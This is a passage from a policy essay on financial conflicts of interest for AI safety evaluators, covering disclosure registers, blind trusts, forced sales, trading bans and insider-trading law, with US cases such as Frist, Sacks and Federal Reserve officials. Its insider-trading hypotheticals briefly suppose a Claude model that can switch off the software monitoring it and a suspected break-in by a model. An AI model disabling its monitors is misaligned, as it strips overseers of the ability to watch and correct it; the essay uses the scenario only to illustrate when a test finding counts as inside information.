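Even a perfect entry leaves readers to decide how far to discount the report. The guessers in the coin experiment discounted too little even though they knew about the conflict, and most members of the public would do no better. A company's board committee or a government office can more practically ask someone without shares to repeat the tests on which the conclusion depends. They could use the register to choose which tests to repeat, and nobody would have to estimate the bias.

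Who enforces the register may matter most. The House leaves enforcement to a committee of its own members, and the Office of Government Ethics can review a disclosure report but not correct it. Letting the lab check its own auditor's declarations would be worse, because a lab that expects a favorable audit has no reason to object to an auditor who owns its shares. A licensing office like the one the FRONTIER Act would create would be a better choice. It could check entries against brokerage statements, which would catch omissions that journalists can't see, and remove someone from an audit before the work begins.

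A late fee should also grow with the value of the holding. If the fee were 1% of that value for each week of delay, the evaluator with $830,000 of shares would owe $8,300 a week, while the STOCK Act's fee would be $200 however long the delay. An auditor with $5,000 of stock who filed a week late would owe only $50.

If *Nothing to Declare* is a good guide, much of the register's benefit would come before anyone reads it, because auditors with a few thousand dollars in a lab's shares would probably sell them to avoid an embarrassing entry next to their name. An auditor with millions in shares has a much stronger reason to keep them and accept the embarrassment, so the register would probably remove many small conflicts and leave the largest ones in place.

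The register would also help readers if it listed the fees each lab pays, particularly as a share of the audit firm's income. But a firm whose only customers are AI labs would have to publish the same conflict with every report.

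## How blind trusts and forced sales have worked

American officials whose investments create a serious conflict of interest often have to do more than disclose it. Many promise to sell the investments, and a few put them in a blind trust, where an independent trustee manages the money without telling the official what it is invested in.

### Setting up a blind trust

A blind trust counts under federal ethics law only if the Office of Government Ethics certifies it. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the procedure:

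1. The official consults the ethics office before approaching a trustee.
2. The official proposes a bank or investment adviser that has no business or family ties to them. No individual may control more than 10% of it.
3. The ethics office approves the trustee and checks the trust document against its own model.
4. The official signs the document and transfers the assets. The public can see the list.
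5. The trustee buys and sells without consulting the official, who receives the trust's total value every quarter and its income once a year.

The official and the trustee may communicate about the trust only in writing, and the ethics office must approve each message in advance. The official can ask for cash or say they prefer growth to income, but can't ask for shares in a particular industry. The trustee files the trust's tax return and may not show it to the official. A deliberate breach can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,132.

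The assets that an official puts into a blind trust aren't blind at first, because the official knows what they are. Someone who transfers $830,000 of Anthropic shares still has a financial interest in Anthropic under section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, until the trustee reports that it has sold all the shares or that they are worth less than $1,000. Investments that the trustee buys later don't count as financial interests, even if they include stock in a lab whose models the official tests, since the official wouldn't know which company to favour.

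A second type, the qualified diversified trust, removes the conflict from the first day. But no company may make up more than 5% of the trust's initial portfolio, and no economic sector more than 20%. The portfolio also can't include companies that do substantial business in the official's main area of work, so a government AI tester couldn't put AI lab shares in one.

The Office of Government Ethics' 2017 pamphlet *The Qualified Trust Program* says there have been "very few" trusts of either type in the executive branch. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* reports that 29,141 officials filed public financial reports for 2021.

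The pamphlet explains that trusts are expensive and burdensome, and that officials lose all control over their investments. Selling the asset or moving into diversified funds is usually simpler. The ethics office considers trusts most useful for people with large fortunes whose work affects many industries, and generally advises against them for people with moderate savings or duties in only a few industries. Most government AI testers probably have both moderate savings and duties in only a few industries.

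Presidents don't have to use a blind trust, because section 208 doesn't apply to them. Goddard (2026), in *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts*, quotes a Washington Post report that President Trump has no blind trust and has kept buying and selling stocks in office, while his family's businesses have become more involved in AI.

### Two politicians who knew what they owned

Bill Frist, the Republican leader of the US Senate, came under investigation over shares that his blind trusts held in HCA, a hospital chain his family had helped found. The Senate has its own rules for trusts, and its ethics committee had cleared Frist to work on health care bills because his family didn't have a controlling interest in HCA.

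On 13 June 2005 Frist decided to sell all the HCA stock held in trusts for himself, his wife and his children. The managers of one trust reported on 1 July that its shares had been sold, and the managers of the other reported the same on 8 July, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Frist’s stock sale getting scrutiny*. Days later HCA warned that its profits would disappoint investors. Jonathan Katz reported that the shares peaked at $58.22 on 22 June and fell to $49.90 on 13 July. Anyone who sold $1 million of stock at the peak avoided a loss of about $143,000 by 13 July.

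Frist could order the sale because Senate rules let members tell a trustee to sell anything they know was in the trust from the start. David Becker, a former general counsel of the SEC, objected that blind trusts don't normally work that way (Consumer Watchdog's *Frist sold hospital stock during HCA insider sell-off*). Frist also had some idea of what the trusts contained. The Sun Journal described letters recording new HCA stock going into the family's trusts, including one block worth $250,000 to $500,000.

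The SEC issued a subpoena, and the watchdog group Common Cause asked the Senate to investigate. Frist denied having inside information about the profit warning and said steps towards the sale had begun in April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Demands Frist Stock Sale Details*. He said he wanted to remove the appearance of a conflict. Prosecutors and SEC staff closed their joint inquiry after 18 months without bringing charges, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No charges as Frist stock inquiry ends* (2007).

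The outcome gives no reason to think that Frist traded illegally. But the trusts couldn't protect him from suspicion, because he had chosen when to start the sale. Executive branch rules let an official order such a sale only if new duties have created a conflict and the ethics office approves. Frist had already led the Senate's Republicans for more than two years, so he would have struggled to meet the first condition.

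Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had a similar problem with options. Canadian ministers must sell their publicly traded shares or put them in a blind trust within 120 days of taking office. Carney, who had chaired the investment company Brookfield Asset Management, used a trust in 2025. Company filings valued his unexercised Brookfield options at about US$6.8 million at the end of 2024. Because Carney knew about the options, the ethics commissioner also agreed on a screen to keep him out of decisions involving Brookfield and about 100 related companies.

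Carney's screen was sensible, but it relied on his chief of staff and the country's top civil servant to spot conflicts. It also didn't cover policies that apply generally. In AI, a similar screen might keep an official away from a contract with Anthropic while letting them help write safety rules for every lab, which could affect Anthropic's value far more.

### Promising to sell

Officials who don't use a trust usually resolve a serious conflict through an ethics agreement, in which they promise to sell an asset, stay out of certain decisions or resign from an outside job. They normally have three months to do this, though the ethics office can extend the deadline in cases of unusual hardship.

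The office checks compliance mainly by reviewing paperwork. An official who has promised to sell shares has to send written notice of the sale, but the regulation doesn't require a brokerage statement. In 2019 the office refused to certify the financial report of Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary in Trump's first term, because he had reported selling shares in a bank when he still owned them. He had also sold a much larger holding, in the investment company Invesco, months after he was supposed to. Brokerage statements would have exposed both problems.

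Compliance may have worsened recently. In *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026) examined the ethics office's 2025 survey of more than 140 federal offices and agencies. They found less compliance with ethics rules and a persistent failure to report and prosecute violations. They work for the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter ethics rules, but the agencies supplied the data.

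### Tax relief for forced sales

Selling shares that have risen in value can mean a large tax bill. An official who gets a certificate of divestiture from the ethics office can postpone capital gains tax on a sale that the conflict rules require. The official must get the certificate before selling and put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days.

Suppose a tester acquired 10,000 Anthropic shares when they were worth $25 and sells them at $83. The tester gains $580,000 and, at a 20% rate, would owe $116,000 in tax. A certificate lets the tester reinvest the full $830,000 instead of $714,000, but they still owe tax on the original gain when they sell the new investment. If the new fund grows by 6% a year and the tester sells it after five years, they end up about $31,000 better off than without the certificate. The relief is therefore worth much less than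 the $116,000 tax bill, but it means the tester doesn't have to find that money to take a government job.

Some lab equity doesn't qualify because the relief covers only capital gains, and the tax code treats the profit on many employee stock options as ordinary income. An official may sell just enough to get below the $15,000 exemption for small holdings, but the office won't issue another certificate if the remaining shares then rise above the limit. Selling everything would be safer with a share price as volatile as Anthropic's.

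The Government Publishing Office's 2015 edition of the tax code limits certificates to executive branch staff, judicial officers, and their spouses and dependent children. It excludes special government employees, the temporary experts whom agencies often bring in from industry. A METR employee or a private auditor who sold the same shares for the same reason would owe the $116,000 straight away.

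Congress could extend the relief to auditors who must sell under a licensing rule like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Some people might then take an audit job just long enough to diversify their wealth without paying tax first, so the extension would need a minimum period of service.

### The waivers for David Sacks

The government can also waive the conflict rules. The venture capitalist David Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025, as a special government employee. That status is for people who work no more than 130 days a year, and it let him remain a partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures.

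Sacks and the firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks was also selling stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo described by Axios (2025). As a special government employee, Sacks couldn't get a certificate to postpone the tax on these sales.

Two White House waivers covered much of what he still held. The cryptocurrency waiver put his remaining stakes in the industry's private companies at under 3.8% of his investment assets. The White House acknowledged that his work could affect their value, but concluded that the interest was "not so substantial" that it would compromise his service. The AI waiver rested on a similar judgement, according to *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025).

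David Sacks and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, said Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and promised in advance not to prosecute. Sacks replied that selling investments had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

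The claim of approval is open to question. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pointed out that the cryptocurrency waiver mentioned consulting the ethics office but left the decision to the White House. She asked what the office had advised and noted that the public couldn't check the 3.8% figure because Sacks's financial report was confidential.

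A percentage test has some logic, since losing $10,000 matters less to a billionaire than to a junior researcher, but it allows very large conflicts. If Sacks had $1 billion of investments, 3.8% would be $38 million. A researcher with $200,000 in savings, including $20,000 of Anthropic stock, would have 10% at stake and look more compromised. If both stakes fell 5%, the researcher would lose $1,000 and Sacks would lose $1.9 million. Few members of the public would trust a safety report more because its author's stake was a small share of a large fortune.

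The time limit was hard to check too. In a September 2025 letter, eight lawmakers asked Sacks to list the days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. Craft Ventures said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under it, but there was no public count of his days. By July 2026 Sacks had left the post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

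Another waiver is closer to an AI evaluator's situation. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026) relayed a report that the government had let an unnamed SEC investigator keep stock in companies under investigation. Waivers make sense when an agency badly needs someone who can't sell. Listed shares are usually easy to sell, so an AI evaluator who owns them would seldom have that reason for a waiver once a lock-up ends.

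### Lab shares that are hard to sell

A blind trust is a poor fit for someone whose main asset is stock in one lab. Suppose an evaluator gives a trustee 10,000 Anthropic shares that can't be sold for six months because of a lock-up. The evaluator knows what the trust holds and still loses $41,500 if the price falls 5%, so the conflict would end only when the shares were sold. Federal rules would also require the ethics office to approve the transfer, because assets placed in a blind trust normally have to be free of restrictions on sale.

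Shares in a private company such as OpenAI can be even harder for a trustee to sell, since finding a buyer may take years. Andrew Ho, the former employee with $700,000 of OpenAI equity, wouldn't have become any more independent by giving it to a bank to hold in a blind trust.

The simplest plan for locked-up shares is to sell them as soon as the lock-up ends and do no work on that lab's models until then. The eCFR gives the example of a safety board employee who owns airline stock. Until she has sold it, she stays out of accident investigations involving that airline, and she tells her supervisor and subordinates not to send her such cases. A traditional six-month lock-up would overrun the usual three-month deadline for selling, but the regulation's extension for hardship could cover it. The evaluation group should set a short deadline for selling after the lock-up ends, such as five trading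 days, to give the evaluator less freedom to choose a profitable moment.

An independent trustee with orders to sell would remove that choice entirely. The evaluator would give one irrevocable instruction before starting any work that might produce inside information, and the trustee would sell the shares over, say, the ten weeks after the lock-up ends. This would avoid Frist's difficulty, but the evaluator would still have a stake until the last sale. Halfway through, with 5,000 shares left, a 5% fall would cost the evaluator $20,750. An evaluation group could reduce the expense by hiring one trustee for all its staff.

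The evaluator could also swap the shares for a stake in an exchange fund, which pools shares in different companies contributed by its investors. Investors can usually postpone capital gains tax, so this is the closest equivalent to a certificate of divestiture for people outside government. If 2% of the fund was in Anthropic, a 5% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the evaluator $830. But investors generally have to stay for about seven years to get the full tax benefit, and many funds accept only wealthy people. A fund may also refuse locked-up shares, or AI stock if it already holds plenty.

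The table compares these plans, plus a fixed-price sale, for 10,000 shares worth $83 each. In a fixed-price sale, a buyer agrees today on the price to pay when the shares become available.

| Plan | Loss from a 5% fall during the lock-up | Who chooses when to sell | Capital gains tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell after the lock-up | $41,500 | The evaluator, within any deadline | Due on the sale |
| Trustee with orders to sell | $41,500 | The trustee | Due on the sale |
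| Swap into an exchange fund after the lock-up | $41,500 | The evaluator and the fund | Usually postponed |
| Fixed-price sale agreed in advance | None | The contract sets the date | Usually due on completion |

Only the fixed-price sale removes the stake before the shares can change hands. Ian Hogarth's agreement with the British government worked this way, and a similar agreement could work for OpenAI shares. Lock-ups commonly forbid such deals, so the lab and the banks that ran its offering would have to make an exception for people who move into evaluation.

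The buyer would probably want a discount for taking on the risk. A 15% discount would cost the evaluator $124,500, more than the tax bill in the earlier example. An evaluation group could cover some of that loss for a specialist it badly needed, or have the specialist test other companies' models until the lock-up ended.

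## How trading bans have worked

A forced sale removes someone's current stake, but it doesn't stop them from buying the same shares again next month. A trading ban applies for as long as they hold the job. Politicians use "stock trading ban" for rules of very different strength, and some of these rules leave the main conflict in place.

### Bans on buying, trading and owning

A ban on buying lets people keep the shares they already have. Suppose an evaluator joins a testing group with 10,000 Anthropic shares worth $830,000. The ban stops the evaluator from buying more, but a 5% fall after a bad finding would still cost them $41,500. For a colleague who arrives with no shares, the ban works as well as a ban on ownership. It therefore does least about the people with the largest conflicts, who are often former lab employees. The ban also has to specify whether exercising an old employee stock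 option counts as buying.

A ban on all trading prevents an evaluator from selling a holding before an alarming report comes out, but it also prevents them from selling to remove the conflict of interest. The British government imposed such a ban on one of its appointees.

A ban on ownership removes an evaluator's financial stake, but evaluators who already own shares have to sell them first. That sale can also be a problem if the evaluator already knows something about the model that isn't public.

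| Type of ban | What happens to the 10,000 shares | Loss from a 5% fall | Can the evaluator sell before a bad report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | The evaluator may keep or sell them | $41,500 | Yes, unless another rule prevents it |
| All trading | The evaluator must keep them | $41,500 | No |
| Owning | The evaluator must sell them | None after the sale | Only if the deadline for selling falls after the evaluator learns of the problem |

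### The dispute in Congress

Congress has argued for years about which of these bans to impose on itself. The main Republican proposal, the Stop Insider Trading Act, would bar members, their spouses and their dependent children from buying individual stocks. They could keep the stocks they own and sell them after giving 7 to 14 days' public notice. Widely held funds would be exempt, according to Roll Call's *Congressional stock-trading bill passes the House* (2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Steil, Nunn, Bice help House advance Stop Insider Trading Act to Senate* (2026), anyone who bought stock in breach of the act would have to sell it.

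The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026 by 232 votes to 198, with 13 Democrats in favour. Republicans had attached an unrelated rule requiring voters to show photo ID, which Democrats called a poison pill. On 30 September the Senate voted 53 to 47 to take up the bill, seven short of the 60 votes needed, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers’ stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

Bryan Steil, the bill's Republican sponsor, reintroduced it after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. Republican leaders pulled a vote planned for 1 December because some of their members thought the bill too weak. The House cleared the way for debate the next day, as Griffiths (2026) reported in *Congressional Stock Trading Ban Is Back*, but the bill stalled again before a final vote. On 4 December Republicans unveiled a version that is still a ban on buying but also covers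 the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court. They expected the House to vote on it the following week, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has promised that House Democrats will pass a broader ban in January.

The rival proposal, a ban on ownership, appears in the U.S. Senate's *Restore Trust in Congress Act* (2026), which says that members may not "directly or indirectly, own or trade a covered investment". Current members would have 180 days to sell and new members 90. PolicyRisk's *Restore Trust in Congress Act*, a summary of the House version, says ethics offices could extend the deadline for assets that are hard to sell or haven't vested.

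Republican Chip Roy of Texas and Democrat Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island helped lead the group behind this bill, which never had a committee hearing. A petition to force a vote had 84 of the required 218 signatures in July, according to Roll Call's *Dashed dreams for consensus group ahead of stock trading vote* (2026). By then Democratic leaders had introduced their own bill, the *Restore Trust in Government Act*, which extends the ownership ban to the president and vice president. A Senate committee approved another ownership ban in 2025, but it hasn't reached the Senate floor.

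### What each side argues

The ban on buying would still let a member sell an existing holding before bad news, so Steil goes too far when he says it "ensures no lawmaker can profit off of insider information". Requiring a week's notice might change little, as Bill Frist's 2005 sale of hospital shares shows. The sale led to an investigation but no charges. If Frist had given notice on 13 June, the day he decided to sell, he could have sold between 20 and 27 June, well before the price fell in July. Public notice might have made investors suspicious and lowered the price he got, but it wouldn't have stopped the sale.

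A better argument for Steil's bill is that it improves on the present rules and has a chance of passing. Roy called it "a good step forward", though he preferred to make members sell. Tim Burchett, a Republican from Tennessee who also wanted a stricter rule, voted for it because he didn't want to kill the effort. The weaker bill got much further than the stronger one, but it isn't law either, and in December some Republicans opposed it partly because it was weak.

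Magaziner objects that the bill "doesn't ban stock trading in Congress or anywhere else". A senator who arrives with $1 million of bank stock could keep it while voting on bank rules. Supporters of divestment are right to want to remove the reason for a biased vote as well as the chance to trade on a tip. But Roll Call reports that some members think the existing requirements deter insider trading well enough, while others don't want to give up a key source of income. A member could replace much of that income by investing in a fund, as Burchett told his colleagues to do.

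The two sides also disagree about who a ban should cover. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supports the December version because it includes all three branches of government. An audit firm would also have to decide who to cover, and its staff could reasonably resent a ban that exempted the firm's owners.

Under the version the House passed in July, the penalty for a breach is $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, whichever is greater, plus any net gain. This is far more than the $200 fee for reporting a trade late. But a member who secretly buys $50,000 of stock on a tip, expecting a 5% gain, would expect to make $2,500 if nobody notices. A member who is caught gives up the gain and pays another $5,000. The purchase is profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty is more than one in three. The House and Senate ethics committees would impose the penalties, and the House committee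 dismissed the late-reporting cases against Pat Fallon and Tom Suozzi.

The bill would also be a poor template for AI. CBS News' *House passes bill to limit stock purchases by members of Congress* (2026) describes it as a ban on buying publicly traded stocks, and an AI rule with that limit would cover shares in Anthropic but not in OpenAI.

### The Federal Reserve's rules

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, already has a trading ban. It followed a scandal in September 2021, when financial disclosures showed that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made several stock trades of at least $1 million each in 2020, a year when the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded in property investment trusts. Both men announced their departures that month, Rosengren for health reasons. The Fed's inspector general concluded in 2024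 that their trading hadn't broken the rules of the time but had created the appearance of a conflict.

The committee that sets interest rates adopted stricter rules in February 2022. Senior officials may not buy individual stocks or funds that concentrate on one sector. They also can't hold individual bonds or cryptocurrencies, sell short or use derivatives, which are contracts that bet on the price of something else. Officials had 12 months to get rid of prohibited holdings, and new ones have six. For the securities they may still trade, they generally have to do three things:

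1. Give 45 days' notice, which they can't withdraw.
2. Get approval before the trade.
3. Keep what they buy for at least a year.

Without the Fed's ban on withdrawing a notice, staff could still trade on what they learn at work. Suppose an AI evaluation group copied the 7-to-14-day notice in Steil's bill but let staff change their minds. An evaluator could file a new notice every week so that one was always in force, let each lapse until a test went badly, and then sell. Under the Fed's rule, they would have to make every sale they announced. The Fed's longer wait also helps, because someone who gave notice on the last day of a test couldn't sell for more than six weeks, by which time the report might be public.

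The one-year holding period would suit AI evaluators less well. It makes quick profits from inside information difficult, but it would also prolong the conflict of interest for an evaluator who buys shares in a lab. Someone who bought in January would still own the shares during every test of that lab's models until the following January. A holding period makes sense for broad funds, which are mostly what Fed officials can still buy.

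Two officials have since had trouble with the Fed's trading rules, and in both cases someone else placed the trades. Raphael Bostic, then president of the Atlanta Fed, disclosed in October 2022 that outside managers had traded for his accounts when officials were barred from trading. Some of these trades predated the new rules. The inspector general found that he had broken the rules but found no evidence that he had used confidential information.

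The other official was Adriana Kugler, a member of the Fed's board. In 2024 she reported that her husband had bought shares in Apple and the restaurant chain Cava without her knowledge. She resigned in August 2025. Documents released that November showed further trades in individual stocks, some close to the Fed's meetings. The Fed's ethics office had referred the matter to the inspector general. Kugler again said her husband had traded without her knowledge.

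These cases show that the rule works badly if officials only promise to follow it. A spouse or money manager may make a trade without knowing it is forbidden, and the official may have taken part in several decisions before a disclosure form reveals it. An evaluation group could catch such trades within days if brokers sent it statements for every account in the household.

### Trading by SEC staff

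SEC staff work under looser rules. They may own most individual stocks, but not shares in firms the SEC regulates directly, such as stockbrokers. Under rules that took effect in 2010, they need approval for each trade and must normally keep what they buy for six months. They can't sell short, trade options or buy shares in a company under investigation. The rules also cover spouses and minor children.

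In *Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees* (2014), Shivaram Rajgopal and Roger White examined SEC employees' trades using records that began in 2009. They built a hypothetical portfolio by buying the stocks employees bought and betting against the ones they sold. The portfolio beat its expected return by about 8.5% a year in American shares. The gain came from the sales, since the stocks employees bought performed about as expected. Employees tended to sell a company's stock before the SEC announced enforcement action against it.

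This pattern looks like insider trading, but the SEC's own rules could also explain it. An SEC spokesman said at the time that the ethics office had approved every trade, and that most of the sales were compulsory because staff have to sell a company's shares before working on its case. A lawyer who joined a fraud investigation would therefore have to sell just before the bad news came out. The records didn't name the employees, so the study couldn't separate compulsory sales from opportunistic ones.

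Even the innocent explanation is a problem, because the sale that removes the lawyer's conflict also lets the lawyer avoid a loss, which the buyer of the shares then suffers. The same could happen at an AI evaluation group that let staff own lab shares until it assigned them to a case. Suppose the group asked an evaluator with 10,000 Anthropic shares to investigate a suspected break-in by a Claude model, and told them to sell first. If the news later cut the share price by 5%, the evaluator would have avoided a $41,500 loss by obeying the rule. The group can prevent this by requiring everyone to sell when they join, before they know which models look dangerous.

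The study is also relevant to the debate in Congress, because a ban on buying would not have prevented SEC employees' unusual returns if they came entirely from sales. Lawmakers may trade differently from regulators, but the result is a reason to doubt that purchases are the main danger.

Another drawback of approving trades one at a time is that a refusal can reveal confidential information. If an ethics office that normally lets staff buy shares in Meta suddenly refuses, the employee can guess that something is happening at Meta. Approval also depends on staff asking for it. David Humphrey, an SEC employee until 2014, hid years of options trading from the ethics office, and in 2017 agreed to pay more than $100,000 to settle the SEC's charges.

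### Lists of prohibited companies

Regulators with a clearly defined industry can use a simpler rule and list the companies whose shares staff may not own. The FDA bars employees who file financial disclosure reports, and their spouses and minor children, from holding shares in "significantly regulated" organisations. These are broadly companies that make at least 10% of their sales from products the FDA regulates, and the agency publishes a list of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar list for many of its staff, which includes companies that run or design nuclear plants.

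A list is easy to follow, and software can check it against brokerage statements. It also doesn't reveal current investigations, because it stays the same whatever the agency is working on.

Choosing which companies a ban should cover is harder in AI. A test based on sales, like the FDA's, could miss Amazon, which matters to an evaluator of Claude largely because it owns part of Anthropic. It could also miss a start-up that releases a dangerous model before it has any sales. An AI list would need to name developers, their large shareholders and their main suppliers, and someone would have to update it as investments changed.

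The table compares the rules. The first two rows are proposals and the others are in force.

| Rule | Shares that people already own | Family members covered | Main check on trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Insider Trading Act | They may keep them | Spouse and dependent children | Public notice before a sale |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | They must sell within 180 days, or 90 for new members | Spouse and dependent children | Ethics offices supervise sales |
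| Federal Reserve | They must dispose of prohibited holdings | Spouse and minor children | 45 days' notice and approval |
| SEC | They may keep most, but not those of firms it regulates directly | Spouse and minor children | Approval for each trade |
| FDA and nuclear regulator | They must sell those on the list | Spouse and minor children | Financial disclosure reports |

### How much the record can prove

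None of these cases shows that a ban made anyone's judgement more impartial. Rajgopal and White's records began when the SEC started collecting them, so they can't be compared with trades under the old system. Disclosure revealed Kaplan's and Rosengren's trades, and nobody has measured whether the Fed's decisions changed after 2022. There is little public evidence on how often FDA and nuclear staff break their agencies' rules on prohibited investments.

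Most federal agencies have no list of banned companies and rely on officials to step aside from particular decisions. Conflicts of interest are common under these rules. In October 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 2,600 federal officials had disclosed investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time. The figure doesn't show that these officials did anything wrong, and many of them may have had no part in the decisions that mattered to those companies.

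If Congress passed the Restore Trust in Congress Act, researchers could get better evidence. They could compare how members who had to sell bank stock voted on bank rules before and after the sale. Members who had never owned bank stock would show how much voting changed for other reasons. Steil's bill would be much less useful for this because it would let members keep their bank stock.

Evidence on recruitment is just as scarce. In February 2005 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, announced that thousands of employees would have to sell their drug and biotechnology shares. Scientists protested that the agency would lose good people, and the final rules that August required only about 200 senior officials to sell. The case shows that a broad ban can provoke enough opposition to defeat it, but not how many people would have left. The rules also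 stopped staff from doing paid consulting for drug companies, which many of them minded at least as much.

### A ban for people who judge a few companies

Members of Congress vote on bills that affect industries as different as banking and health care, so a ban on owning conflicting stocks has to cover almost every company. An AI evaluator judges perhaps half a dozen developers, so a ban would be much less restrictive. The evaluator could still buy shares in thousands of other companies and hold a broad index fund.

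The best fit is therefore a ban like the nuclear regulator's, which forbids owning shares in companies on a published list. For AI, the list might contain Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, plus Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia because they invest in the labs or sell to them. The ban should cover private shares, options and funds that concentrate on AI. It should also forbid short selling and other bets on the listed companies.

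The ban should apply from the day someone joins. It should cover everyone who can influence a report and the people they share finances with. Locked-up shares need an exception, but their owners should not work on the company's models until they have sold them. When the group adds a developer to the list, 90 days would be a reasonable time to sell, as long as the group adds companies when they announce a frontier model, not when it agrees to test one.

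Brokers should send statements for all the accounts, and outside money managers should get the list in writing. These steps might have prevented Bostic's problem and revealed Kugler's sooner. Staff wouldn't need permission to trade anything not on the list. Evaluators whose partners hold a lab's unvested shares can't comply yet, so they shouldn't test that lab's models or those of its direct rivals. If that leaves them with nothing to test, the group will have to find them other work.

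## Trading on safety findings before they are public

Even under a strict ban on owning AI shares, some people could still profit from an unpublished safety finding. Evaluators who join with locked-up stock may have to keep it for months, lab staff would probably be exempt, and anyone can bet on a prediction market. The main restraint on these people is the law on inside information. The sums involved are large. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion when trading began, an average of almost $44 million each, though early employees probably hold much of it.

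### When a test result is inside information

Suppose Anthropic hires an outside group to test an unreleased Claude model. On Monday an evaluator discovers that the model can switch off the software that monitors it. Fixing this will probably delay the launch by three months, and the report is due in six weeks. The evaluator sells some Anthropic shares on Tuesday. To show that this was illegal insider trading, the SEC would have to establish four things:

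1. The finding was important to investors.
2. It wasn't public.
3. The evaluator had a duty not to exploit it.
4. The evaluator traded while aware of it.

The Supreme Court treats information as important if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would care about it. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size. If a delay is 70% likely and would cut the share price by 6%, the expected fall is 4.2%. For Anthropic, with about 13.4 billion shares at $83 each, that is a fall of $47 billion, and a court would very likely call the finding important. It probably wouldn't say the same of a way around the model's safeguards that Anthropic can block in an afternoon.

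Many findings fall between these two, and the law sets no percentage threshold. But an evaluator who sells shares after seeing a finding will struggle to argue later that it was trivial. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), insiders at a mining company bought its shares after seeing a very promising drill sample. The appeals court treated their purchases as evidence that the sample was important.

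A reassuring result can also be inside information. If investors fear a delay and an evaluator knows the model has passed, buying shares before the report comes out is as illegal as selling before bad news.

A finding is public only once investors in general can learn of it and have had time to react. Sharing it with Anthropic's whole staff or a government office does not make it public. To give investors that time, companies often make insiders wait one or two full trading days after an announcement before trading. News on a small research group's website may take longer to reach investors than a company press release.

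The SEC's rule requires only that the seller was aware of the information. Someone who sells to pay for a house is still liable, unless they arranged the sale before they knew. An evaluator who learns of a good result and cancels a planned sale hasn't traded, so the law doesn't apply. If an evaluator passes the finding to a brother who then trades, both can be liable.

### How an outside evaluator acquires the duty

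Anthropic's employees owe a duty to its shareholders, while an outside evaluator's duty comes from a promise to whoever supplied the information. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury stock and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed Pillsbury's shareholders no duty, but the Court held that secretly using confidential information for his own profit deceived his firm and its client.

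Under an SEC rule from 2000, the duty also arises whenever someone agrees to keep information confidential. An evaluator does this by signing a testing contract with the lab, or by signing a confidentiality agreement with an employer that has such a testing contract.

It is less certain that a promise of secrecy alone makes trading illegal. The SEC sued the investor Mark Cuban in 2008 for selling shares in an internet company after allegedly agreeing to keep its planned share offering secret. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that a promise to keep information secret isn't a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A testing contract should therefore state that evaluators won't use what they learn to trade or bet on anything.

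Someone who finds a flaw by using a product on sale, without a contract, usually has no such duty. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, which bet against St. Jude's stock and then published the claims. The shares fell about 5% that day. MedSec's pay depended partly on how well the bet did. The FDA later confirmed that some of the equipment was vulnerable, so the incentive to find fault had helped expose a real danger.

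A researcher who finds a flaw in a released Claude model could probably bet against the lab before publishing the finding without breaking insider-trading law. Being able to profit this way gives researchers a reason to look hard for flaws, but also to exaggerate them and to publish before the lab can fix them. An evaluation group that also does contract work should forbid these bets, because labs won't give access to people who profit from embarrassing them.

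### Buying a rival's shares or selling a supplier's

An evaluator might avoid Anthropic's stock and buy a competitor's instead. The leading case on such trades is *SEC v. Panuwat*. In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the mid-sized drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Within minutes he bought options on the shares of Incyte, another mid-sized drug company. Investors saw the takeover as a sign that similar companies might be next, and Incyte's shares rose about 8%.

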